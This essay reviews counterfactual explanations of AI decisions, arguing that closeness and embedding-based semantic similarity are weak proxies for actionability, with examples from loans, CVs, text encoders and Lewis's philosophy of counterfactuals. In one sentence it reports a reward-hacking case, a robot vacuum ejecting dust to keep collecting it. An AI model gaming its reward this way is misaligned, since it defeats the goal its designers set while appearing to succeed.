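# Semantic Similarity as a Proxy for Actionability in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems

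## Counterfactual explanations and what makes one actionable

A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's decision describes a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. The usual example is a loan application. A bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan had the income been £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses this example to argue that such explanations could help people understand an automated decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one, without having to know how the model works internally.

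The same form works for text. Wachter and colleagues cite earlier research by Martens and Provost on software that classifies web pages. Each explanation in that research is a set of words that, if removed from the page, would stop the software from classifying it as "adult".

Any decision has many counterfactuals. If a bank refuses a loan, a higher income, a smaller loan or an older account might each have changed the outcome. Most methods choose among counterfactuals by closeness, meaning how little the changed input differs from the original, and researchers often grade the results on the same basis. A small change is easy to state and read, but it may not be one that a person can act on. A separate literature on recourse studies the steps by which someone subject to a decision could obtain a better one.

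### Searching for the nearest different answer

Write x for the original input, f for the model, x′ for the changed input and d for some measure of distance. The standard search is then:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Wachter and colleagues proposed this search with a penalty in place of the hard condition. Their method minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the output the person wants, and raises the weight λ step by step until the model's output on x′ is close enough to y′. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the constrained version and optionally requires x′ to belong to a set of plausible inputs.

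Which counterfactual counts as closest then depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies across the data (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. A change of a few thousand pounds therefore counts for little where incomes vary widely. A sum of absolute changes also tends to favour solutions that leave most features alone, which makes the explanation easier to communicate. They offered this measure as a sensible first choice that others could refine to suit the subject and task. Five years later, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed the methods then in use and found no unified way of measuring closeness. Text has no columns to subtract, so researchers count edits or compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural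 encoder uses to represent a text.

Three more terms recur alongside closeness. Flip rate is the share of proposed counterfactuals that change the model's output; Gajcin and Dusparic, like many others, call this property validity. Sparsity describes how few features a counterfactual changes. Plausibility is whether the changed input could occur in the domain, or looks to a reader as if it could. A counterfactual that gives an applicant an age of minus one is implausible, however close it is to the original input.

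A method can do well on all of these without any information about the person receiving the explanation beyond the input features.

### From a changed input to a possible step

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model. They replace d with a set A(x) of the actions open to someone with features x, and a cost for each action. The search looks for the lowest-cost action a in A(x) for which f(x + a) is the desired outcome. Some features, such as age, admit no action. Others can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one.

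Ustun and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical credit applicant with five credit cards and $3,250 of debt. Any one of three changes would reverse the refusal: going down to three cards, reducing the debt to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. Because the set A(x) defines the permitted actions, the solver can also prove when none of them would change a linear model's output, which means the person has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues point out that Wachter's method cannot establish this because its search is not limited to actionable changes. It may return a change to an immutable attribute even when a feasible change exists.

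The expression x + a is still a simplification, because it treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds an applicant's salary to five times the bank balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactual is the same person with a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and a salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000 reaches the threshold too.

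That second end state lies farther from the applicant's present position, since two numbers have moved. Yet the applicant has to bring about only one of the changes. On the cost measure that Karimi and colleagues adopt, which divides each deliberate change by the range of its feature, the raise costs about half as much as the extra $5,000 of savings. So the closer counterfactual is the more expensive one to carry out. (Plenty of people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a raise of $10,000, which is a point about the cost measure and one that matters below.)

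Karimi and colleagues describe an action as an intervention in which the person sets one feature to a new value and a causal model is used to calculate the effects on the others. They prove that taking actions directly from a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only when the features acted on have no downstream effects on other features. Otherwise the advice may be wasteful, as with the loan, or may fail. In their example, moving a rice paddy uphill also changes its temperature, by about one degree Celsius per hundred metres, so a model that predicts a better yield when only altitude changes may predict no improvement when temperature changes too.

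They also tested the idea on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risk, the distance-based method in effect recommended waiting six years, while the causal method recommended applying the following year for $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the actions derived from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal ones under one type of model and 65 per cent more under another. The researchers calculated effort using a formula they chose and causal equations they fitted to the data, without estimates from the applicants. The percentages therefore show that distance and effort can differ, but are weak evidence of how much they differ in people's lives.

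The causal view distinguishes features that cannot change from features that change only as a result of others. Applicants cannot change their race. They also cannot set their own credit score, but it changes when their salary or savings change. A counterfactual with a better credit score is plausible because similar people with better scores exist, but the applicant cannot make that change directly.

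Applicants differ in what they can change and how easily they can change it. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard constraints, the features a particular person cannot change at all, from soft constraints, which capture how difficult each remaining change would be. Someone might raise their income easily but by no more than 10 per cent, and their savings by 50 per cent but only with great effort. When Budde and colleagues added hard constraints to existing search methods, the recommendations could become substantially less plausible and less likely to flip the decision. A method that scores well for applicants in general may therefore give some of them no useful recommendation. Participants in the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, asked for similar constraints. One, who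 wanted to raise the price of a house, thought the AI should accept constraints on the renovation budget.

### An edit, a person and a goal

These writings suggest that a counterfactual explanation is actionable if a given person can use it to take a step within their power toward one of their goals. Actionability depends on the explanation, the person and the goal, so the same edit can be more actionable for one person or goal than for another. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou show in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* how much depends on the goal by asking which properties a counterfactual needs for each of several uses.

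Counterfactual explanations have to meet the most demanding requirements when they are for the person subject to the decision. A borrower who has been refused a loan needs an edit that is plausible and changes only what the borrower can alter. The choice of distance measure also affects how actionable the edit is. A measure that rewards sparsity gives the borrower fewer features to change, but Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note that it may concentrate the whole change in one feature, and a single large change can be harder to achieve than several small ones.

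An author revising a text can easily change any word and is limited by what they want to say. Suppose a filter rejects the comment "the council's plan is a stupid waste of money" but would accept it with "needless" in place of "stupid", or with "not" after "is". Each edit involves only one word. A critic of the plan could still post the first version, but the second defends the plan. Counting edits cannot distinguish the two, whereas measuring semantic similarity might, which is a large part of its appeal. Either edit would work for someone who only wants to get a comment past the filter.

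Developers and auditors may use counterfactuals to look for faults. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues describe a loan model with two counterfactuals for the same applicant: earn $10,000 more, or earn $1,000 more and be of another gender. The gap between the two suggests gender bias. An auditor can find it only by allowing edits to features that no applicant could change, so Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues hold that counterfactuals used to understand a system should be plausible but need not be actionable. They also drop the plausibility requirement for security engineers probing a system for weaknesses, who want to try inputs such as blank fields and random noise.

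They use "actionable" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean that an edit changes only features the subject of the decision could change. Once the person and the goal are explicit, the gender edit is highly actionable for the auditor, who can retrain the model or stop its release. It may even be actionable for the applicant, if the applicant's goal is to challenge the refusal. When Wachter and colleagues modelled law students' grades, the counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race. No student can act on that as advice, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race, and so possible grounds for a complaint. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In all these cases, the distance between the original and the edit is the same for every reader and purpose.

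Budde and colleagues say that without causal modelling, counterfactual explanations are mainly useful for auditing and debugging. For loan applicants, this follows fairly directly from the salary example, but it is too strong for writers, who can usually make the edit exactly as shown.

### What people say and what they do

Observing whether people act on explanations takes a long time, so researchers tend to ask them instead. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision, and presents a seven-item questionnaire based on this definition. Respondents rate, for example, whether they can identify at least one feasible action and whether the information fits their own circumstances. Singh and colleagues tested the questionnaire on crowd workers,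 who read about fictional loan applicants and fictional employees who might resign. Because no participant had a loan at stake, Singh and colleagues describe the ratings as perceived actionability.

People may rate advice as actionable but not act on it, or rate it poorly and follow it anyway. A reader may find "raise your income by half" clear and judge it feasible for the applicant in the story, yet be unable to do it themselves. Advice that looks patronising on a survey may be followed by someone who has rent to pay. A person may also take the step and still not get the loan because the bank has since replaced its model, although the usual formulations of recourse assume that the model stays fixed. A rating therefore bears most directly on whether people can identify a step, and less directly on whether they will take it or get the result.

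### When a proxy is good enough

Researchers still need something they can compute. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts automatic measures of explanation quality from 362 publications into 41 groups, and attributes the popularity of such measures to the time and cost they save over experiments with people. It also warns that technical correctness and plausibility to humans do not necessarily go together. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure. Closeness could be an adequate proxy for actionability if it passes three tests.

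Given several counterfactuals for the same person and goal, the proxy should rank them in the same order as actionability would. Singh and colleagues checked their questionnaire this way. One group of participants picked the more actionable of two explanations, a different group rated the same explanations with the questionnaire, and the researchers compared the two orders. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested closeness similarly with 20 crowd workers, whose preferred counterfactuals matched the closeness-based ones in 63.81 per cent of cases. Although 20 people give only a rough estimate and the study measured preferences rather than actions, this is the right kind of comparison, and the result is well short of agreement.

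Users of a proxy that works for loans need to know whether it also works for rejected comments. There is reason to doubt that it does. Singh and colleagues found that context and the participant's role affected the ratings, and they suggest adapting even their questionnaire to each domain. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations in rule-based smart environments, also reports that preferences depended heavily on context, with ordinary causal explanations offering simpler language and counterfactuals more practical content. "Closeness" can also refer to different quantities, such as a weighted sum over income and debt or a comparison of two embeddings, so evidence for one measure is weak evidence for the other.

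**Survival under optimisation.** Most counterfactuals come from a search that minimises distance, and the search will find whatever changes the distance fails to penalise. In the law school data, race took only the values 0 and 1. When Wachter and colleagues minimised a plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactuals included students of race 0.3 and −0.4. After they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search instead shifted the grade averages to −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, although the real averages of the students shown lay between 2.4 and 3.7. Rescaling the distance brought the grades back into range. The problem is worse with images, because a search can flip a classifier's output with changes that a viewer barely perceives. Such an edit is almost identical to the original and gives the viewer nothing to act on, though it would be useful to a security engineer. Gajcin and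 Dusparic mention a parallel from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by maximising a numerical reward. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. The amount of dust collected is a reasonable measure of a vacuum cleaner until the machine learns to maximise it. A distance could fail in the same way, ranking ordinary edits well but misjudging the ones that a generator finds by minimising it, so this test has to use counterfactuals from methods that optimise the score being tested.

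## How semantic similarity is computed and used to score counterfactuals

Semantic similarity should distinguish between the two one-word edits to the comment about the council's plan, replacing "stupid" with "needless" and adding "not". Whether it does so depends on the neural network that turns the texts into numbers and on that network's training examples.

### From two texts to one number

A sentence encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The layers of the network then adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about loans than in one about rivers. Finally, the encoder merges the lists into one, often by averaging them. This list, called the embedding, usually contains several hundred numbers and is the same length for a short comment as for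 a long review.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, treated as arrows from the same point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying two embeddings position by position, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. For (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), the products are 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 4. Each embedding has length √5, so the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Doubling every number in one embedding doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on direction.

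All of the 0.8 comes from the first position. Suppose that position recorded a text's topic and the other two recorded praise and blame, though positions in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. The texts would then take opposite views of the same topic and still score 0.8, so the total alone does not show which parts of their meaning they share. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) formalize this position-by-position reading in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. They transform embeddings to make the positions easier to interpret, then treat the cosine as a sum of similarities, one for each position.

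### One edit on three measures

Changing "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" requires replacing one word and inserting another. The word-level edit distance is therefore two, or 0.4 when divided by the five words of the longer sentence. The character-level edit distance is five.

Tree edit distance counts the nodes that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn a diagram of one sentence's grammar into a diagram of the other's. If each node is a word attached to the word it depends on, the distance is again two, because "real" is relabeled "hoax" and "a" is added. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, expected tree distance to suit text counterfactuals better than a character count, which varies with the length of the replacement word.

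Neither count reflects the fact that the new sentence negates the old one. Cosine similarity computed with MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder, hardly reflects it either. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.81 for the pair.

### Training decides what counts as near

Developers usually start with a network that they have trained to predict missing words, then train it further on pairs of texts that belong together. MPNet's developers used a billion such pairs. A common training objective, for a text q with a matching text p⁺ and non-matching texts p⁻, is to minimise

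−log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻))) ]

The loss falls as q moves towards its match and away from the other texts. In the basic version, those other texts are random picks from the data, and most are on unrelated topics. An encoder can therefore reduce the loss a lot by separating topics, even if it barely separates a claim from its denial. Truong and colleagues also point to an older cause. These networks derive a word's numbers from the contexts it appears in, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts.

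Truong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to place the hedged versions close to the original and the negated ones far from it. The table compares three sentences with "Global warming is real", using the paper's similarity figures and a simple count of word edits.

| Changed sentence | Word edits | MPNet | MPNet after retraining |
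|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax. | 2 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| There is no doubt that global warming is real. | 5 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real. | 8 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The original MPNet places the denial closer than the emphatic agreement, and it ranks the three sentences in the same order as word edits do. After retraining, the agreement ranks first and the denial last.

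Three sentences only illustrate the point, but results on the larger NevIR benchmark support it. Each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and an encoder has to match both queries correctly. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. MPNet scored 8.1 per cent before the retraining and 40.6 per cent after it, but its average score on general search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

The retraining also built in Truong and colleagues' assumption that "I will probably go to school" is closer in meaning to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school" is. That is reasonable for most purposes, but the "probably" might matter a good deal to someone waiting for the speaker at school.

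A more basic worry is that cosine similarity may not have a definite value. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two embeddings position by position and adding the products. Under one common training objective, halving the first number in every item's embedding and doubling it in every user's leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosine similarity between items. For items with embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), halving the first numbers cuts the similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, and doubling them raises it to 0.94. The training objective does not favor any of these versions. Steck and colleagues also find a permitted rescaling under which every item has zero similarity to every other item.

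Their proof covers linear models trained on unnormalised products. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them, and one remedy they suggest is to train on cosine similarity itself. Truong and colleagues used an objective that does this, so the proof does not show that sentence-encoder scores are arbitrary. It is a stronger reason not to reuse embeddings from a network trained for another purpose. For example, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine similarity in BERT, a general language model, understated the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. A score of 0.9 from one encoder may not indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.9 from another.

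### Images and concepts

A common measure for images is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses at several layers, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. It therefore measures visible difference more than meaning. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. As a result, the cosine between two CLIP image embeddings reflects the kind of content that captions mention.

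Encoders of this kind also have trouble with negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that changing a text from "X" to "not X" shifts its embedding by 31 per cent of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. That direction alone ranked images correctly with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The paper concludes that the text embedding contains the negation and that the failure arises in how the model compares text with images.

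Other methods avoid embeddings and describe an input as a set of concepts, such as the objects in a photograph. To score the replacement of one concept with another, they measure how far apart the two are by counting the links between them in a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and their relations. This makes each change easy to inspect, but whoever built the graph decided which concepts count as near. For example, love and hate are only two links apart in a graph that places both directly under "emotion".

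### Where the score enters

Researchers use similarity to steer the search for a counterfactual, to choose among finished candidates, and to report how well a method performed. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, do all of these. Their method finds the words that contribute most to a classifier's decision, masks them, and has a language model propose 50 replacements for each. Every candidate x′ then receives a cost:

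cost(x′) = −( p(y′ | x′) − α · ½(1 − s) )

Here p(y′ | x′) is the classifier's probability for the desired label, s is the cosine similarity between the original and the candidate, and α sets the weight of the similarity term. The search carries forward the candidates with the lowest scores and accepts one when the classifier's probability for the desired label is high enough. The threshold is 65 per cent with two labels and the settings for film reviews.

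For those reviews, Bhan and colleagues set α at 0.3. If one candidate's similarity is 0.1 lower than another's, its penalty is only 0.015 larger, so it is still chosen if the classifier is two percentage points more confident in it. In practice, the similarity term matters mainly when replacements change the classifier's output by about the same amount.

Bhan and colleagues describe the term as a way to preserve the content of the original text, and they chose embeddings because edit distance ignores semantics. In one of their examples, "this was a great film in every sense of the word" becomes "this was a dreadful film in every sense of the word". The edit keeps the topic and nearly all the wording but reverses the reviewer's verdict. In such a case, preserving content can only mean keeping everything except the opinion the classifier was judging.

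*Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) presents CounterfactualGAN, in which a generator network shifts a text's embedding towards the desired output and then back. Training penalises differences between the original and this round-trip version, in both the embedding and the words. This penalty is intended to keep changes small, but no term in the training loss directly measures the distance between the original and the counterfactual that a reader would see.

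Similarity can also be used to filter counterfactuals after the search has finished. TIGTEC produces three counterfactuals for each text, while some competing methods produce only one. For the comparison, Bhan and colleagues kept only the TIGTEC counterfactual most similar to each original text, which raised the method's average similarity from 95.8 to 96.8 per cent. They had already tuned TIGTEC's settings partly on similarity, so the final figure shows how well the method meets a target it was tuned for and is weaker evidence of anything similarity is meant to represent.

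Pushing closeness harder can do damage. MiCE, an earlier text method, ends with a search for the smallest edit that still works. *CREST* (2023), which presents an alternative, reports that optimising directly for closeness can make counterfactuals less valid, less fluent and less varied. (Closeness there means small changes to the text, with no embedding involved.)

Researchers who report the score as a result disagree about what it measures and whether a higher or lower score is better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had language models edit texts to change the models' own answers. They took high MPNet similarity as a sign that an edit was minimal and preserved meaning, but caution that their metrics may not fully capture usefulness to people.

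Robeer and colleagues subtract similarity from 1 and call the result perceptibility. Higher scores are better because readers have to notice a change to learn from it. On short film reviews, CounterfactualGAN scored between 0.32 and 0.41, and a simpler method that fills in masked words scored 0.12. TIGTEC's 96.8 per cent similarity would be a poor result by this standard, but the two studies used different encoders and texts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

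Similarity and edit distance can also rank methods differently. In the film-review comparison, a method called CLOSS changed 2.3 per cent of the words and TIGTEC changed 4.2 per cent, yet TIGTEC had the higher similarity, at 96.8 per cent against 95.4 per cent. When Dobiczek and colleagues compared three generators on sentences from the US Federal Reserve, the one with the smallest edit distance, RELITC, had the largest embedding distance.

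Dobiczek and colleagues' choice of encoder may help explain that result. They took the embeddings from the classifier being explained, and RELITC flipped that classifier's output more often than the other two generators did. A successful flip may itself move a text a long way in the classifier's own embedding space. Bhan and colleagues warn of a related effect in which two texts with the same sentiment count as similar in a sentiment classifier's embedding, whatever their topics. This is only a possible explanation, because the gaps between the three generators were small compared with the variation within each.

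*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lists these uses for counterfactuals: giving insight into a model's predictions, detecting unfairness and providing extra training data. An untested link between similarity and actionability does little harm in these uses.

Bhan and colleagues define plausibility as whether a counterfactual is realistic, feasible and actionable, but they measure it by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model (in this case GPT-2) predicts a text. Perplexity may catch garbled prose, but it doesn't measure what a reader could do. It doesn't always catch nonsense either. For example, their method, TIGTEC, turned a horror synopsis into a "comedy" with "a series of stakes matches in which the cowboys are found decapitated". They acknowledge that their metrics don't guarantee human understanding and recommend experiments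 with people.

### Changes that encoders miss

The most detailed recent test of these blind spots comes from outside the literature on explanations. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined software that uses a cosine threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One check was meant to flag rewrites with a similarity below 0.60, but it flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants who reported chest tightness had a similarity of 0.9608 to a rewrite that said to administer it.

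The lowest score in that test was 0.832, so no rewrite came near the threshold. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the 15 rewrites that kept the meaning scored between 0.869 and 0.993, well inside the range of scores for those that changed it.

Frias also calculated how often the score ranked a faithful rewrite above a harmful one (0.5 is chance, 0 is never). The table gives the figures for the original sentences and for a second set written separately.

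| Type of change | Original set | Separate set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A condition disappears | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The encoder performed close to chance on negation, the best-known weakness. It did much worse on weakened obligations and altered quantities, usually placing sentences with these changes nearer to the original than a faithful paraphrase. The study has a single author and uses small sets of sentences, so the exact values deserve less weight than the pattern.

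Reversing an instruction often means changing one word, while restating it faithfully can mean replacing nearly every word. In Frias's material, natural reversals shared about 72 per cent of their words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6 per cent. Across nine encoder set-ups and 20 original sentences, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. Much of this pattern comes from shared words. When Frias matched the pairs for shared words, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest encoders then separated reversals from paraphrases with scores of 0.79 to 0.90.

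Frias cites 2019 work by Blagec and colleagues in which negated sentences and sentences with antonyms had average cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, higher than genuinely similar pairs. Frias suspects that shared wording partly explains these scores too, so they need the same caution.

The council comment is therefore a favourable case for scoring counterfactuals. Both edits involve one word, so a strong encoder has a fair chance of placing "needless" nearer to the original than "not". The same encoder might still score the one-word reversal as closer than a polite rewrite of the whole comment, even though only the rewrite expresses what the critic means. A fixed threshold does not solve this, since in Frias's tests the best threshold for close wording differed from the best one for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56. Frias also tried correcting the score for shared words, fitting the correction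 on the matched pairs. The corrected score reached 75 per cent balanced accuracy on the original set of rewritten instructions but only 53 per cent, barely above chance, on the separate set.

The names of people, places and organisations may cause similar problems, because different names often appear in the same contexts. This is a prediction based on how encoders learn, not a measured result. The weakness with quantities is better supported, and it is a problem for recourse because the number is often the whole of the advice. "Reduce your debt to $1,000" and "reduce your debt to $3,000" differ by about one token, but the first requires the borrower to repay $2,000 more.

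## Arguments for and against closeness as a stand-in for actionability

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applications for a payroll job. The model rejects a CV that contains the phrase "two years' experience", and a search finds two edits that would each have reversed the decision. One replaces "two" with "five". The other adds the line "Holds a Level 3 payroll certificate". The applicant holds that certificate but forgot to mention it.

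Changing "two" years of experience to "five" replaces one word, while adding the certificate takes six. The experience edit changes less text but requires more effort. The applicant can add the certificate today but needs three more years to reach five years of experience. An encoder would probably also place the experience edit closer to the original, because encoders register altered quantities weakly.

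An invented case like this shows that closeness can mislead, but a defender of the proxy only has to claim that closer edits are usually easier to act on.

### Why small changes should be easier to act on

A counterfactual search needs a limit on how far it can move from the original input. If it only had to find a CV that the model accepts, it could return one from a different person, such as an accountant with twenty years' experience, which the applicant could not act on. The argument for closeness is that small changes tend to take less effort, isolate what made the difference, and leave the person's own content in place.

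Within a single feature, it is almost self-evident that a smaller change takes less effort. Reaching four years' experience takes less time than reaching five. The claim is harder to defend across features, because someone has to decide how many years of experience a certificate is worth. Developers usually base that rate on the spread of their training data. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine one lender whose data equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. The two could give the same applicant different advice, and neither rate reflects what the applicant would find hard. Barocas and colleagues argue for measuring how much money, effort or time a change would take.

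The claim about isolation resembles the reasoning behind a controlled experiment. If two CVs differ in one line and the model accepts only one of them, that line made the difference. After a full rewrite, the applicant could not tell which change mattered. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) cites simplicity as its reason for seeking the closest counterfactual, but adds that several valid counterfactuals often exist and that it is unclear which to show.

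An edit that would have reversed a decision may not address the factor that counted most against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give for refusing credit. One officially suggested method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. For the payroll applicant, the largest gap could well be in experience, even though the certificate would have been enough. Someone deciding whether to stay in payroll might want to know if experience was their main weakness.

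Keeping the person's own content matters for two reasons. First, writers want their text to keep its meaning, which is the strongest argument for using semantic similarity instead of counting changed words. Second, applicants only need to act on the lines of a CV that change. A measure that favors fewer changed lines therefore partly reflects effort, though it doesn't distinguish a change that takes an hour from one that takes three years.

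None of this requires the closest edit to be the best one. Wachter and colleagues warned that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, because relevance also depends on which variables can change and what the individual can do. They suggested offering several different counterfactuals.

### What nearest possible worlds support

Wachter and colleagues describe an ideal counterfactual explanation as a "closest possible world", a phrase they take from the philosophy of "if ... would" statements. In the best-known account, that of the philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, "if it were that A, it would be that C" is true when some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A holds without C. (The account treats statements with an impossible A separately.)

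On Lewis's account, "if the CV had listed the certificate, the model would have accepted it" is true if the model accepts the CV in the worlds most like ours where the CV lists the certificate. It does, so the statement is true, and the statement about five years' experience is true by the same test. Closeness helps to decide whether each statement is true once its "if" clause is given, but it doesn't rank one "if" clause above another, which is what the applicant needs.

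A counterfactual search works backward from the outcome, acceptance, to find the nearest input that produces it. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) calls this diagnostic reasoning. Lewis treats backward readings as legitimate in special contexts but sets them aside as non-standard. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. On the standard reading, if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so one can also argue that if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The backward argument identifies what would have had to be different, but it doesn't help Jim today because he cannot undo the quarrel.

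*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) stays closer to Lewis by joining every nearest input that changes the prediction into a single statement with "or". It measures nearness by the number of features changed. If the employer used a form with one box for five years' experience and another for the certificate, each edit would change one feature, so the explanation would mention both and the applicant would see the useful option. On the written CV, the experience edit changes one word and the certificate edit changes six, so a search for the single closest edit leaves out the certificate.

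Lewis also had to separate the similarity in his account from similarity as people ordinarily judge it. The philosopher Kit Fine had objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world in which the button fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied with an order of priorities:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
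2. Keep particular facts exactly as they are across as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of fact, including in matters people care about greatly.

In the world where the button fails, history diverges from ours when Nixon presses it, and a second small violation of natural law then stops the signal. That violation makes later history only approximately similar to ours (his fingerprints are still on the button), so the world where the signal goes through and causes a nuclear holocaust counts as closer.

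Lewis derived these priorities from counterfactuals that people already accept, and he warned against relying on offhand judgements of similarity. He held that the right weights vary with context and that some resemblances should have no weight, such as the ratio of vowels to consonants when comparing Wittgenstein's writings with Heidegger's. An encoder instead learns its weights from texts that belong together and applies the same weights for every reader and purpose, so Lewis's account gives embedding similarity no special authority.

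One criticism of the account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is relevant to any single similarity score. Arrow's theorem shows that, under minimal conditions, no method can combine individual people's preferences into a coherent collective ranking. Morreau argues that the same holds for combining different respects of similarity into an overall one. Cosine similarity avoids this problem by putting everything on one numerical scale, but the relative weights of the different respects are whatever training produced.

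Nearness also may not reflect the effort a change requires. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) connects nearest worlds with a principle of belief revision, on which a rational person who learns something unexpected changes as few beliefs as possible. This principle limits how much a person must revise to imagine a change, which can be far less than the work needed to make it. A recruiter can easily imagine a CV that lists five years of experience instead of two, but the applicant would have to work for three more years to achieve it.

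### Similarity is symmetric and effort is not

The cosine similarity of two embeddings and the edit distance between two texts are the same in either direction, but the effort of making a change depends on the direction. An applicant with two years' experience needs three more to reach five, while one with five can get down to two by leaving an old job off the CV.

The direction of an edit need not matter for a single applicant, since every candidate edit starts from the same CV. It becomes a problem when one score has to serve several people. Suppose two applicants lack a payroll certificate, which takes a one-day course. The first has two years' experience and could get the job with either five years or the certificate, so the course is the easier route. The second has five years' experience and wants a trainee post, for which the model would accept either two years or the certificate.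 For this applicant, it is easier to leave an old job off the CV than to take the course.

On both CVs, swapping the number is a one-word edit and adding the certificate is a six-word edit. A word count therefore ranks the two edits in the same order for both applicants, which is wrong for one of them. Another symmetric score could rank the edits correctly for both applicants only if it treated the certificate line as a smaller change than the swap on one CV and a larger change on the other.

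Lewis's account suggests that a symmetric distance could still stand in for actionability if the search considered only steps that people can take, as in the action sets of Ustun and colleagues. His standards of similarity are symmetric, yet under them the future depends on the present and the past does not, because of the worlds available for comparison. In his example, a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain could change the course of history, but undoing that change would mean removing the fingerprints, the memories, the click on the tape and the light already travelling into space.

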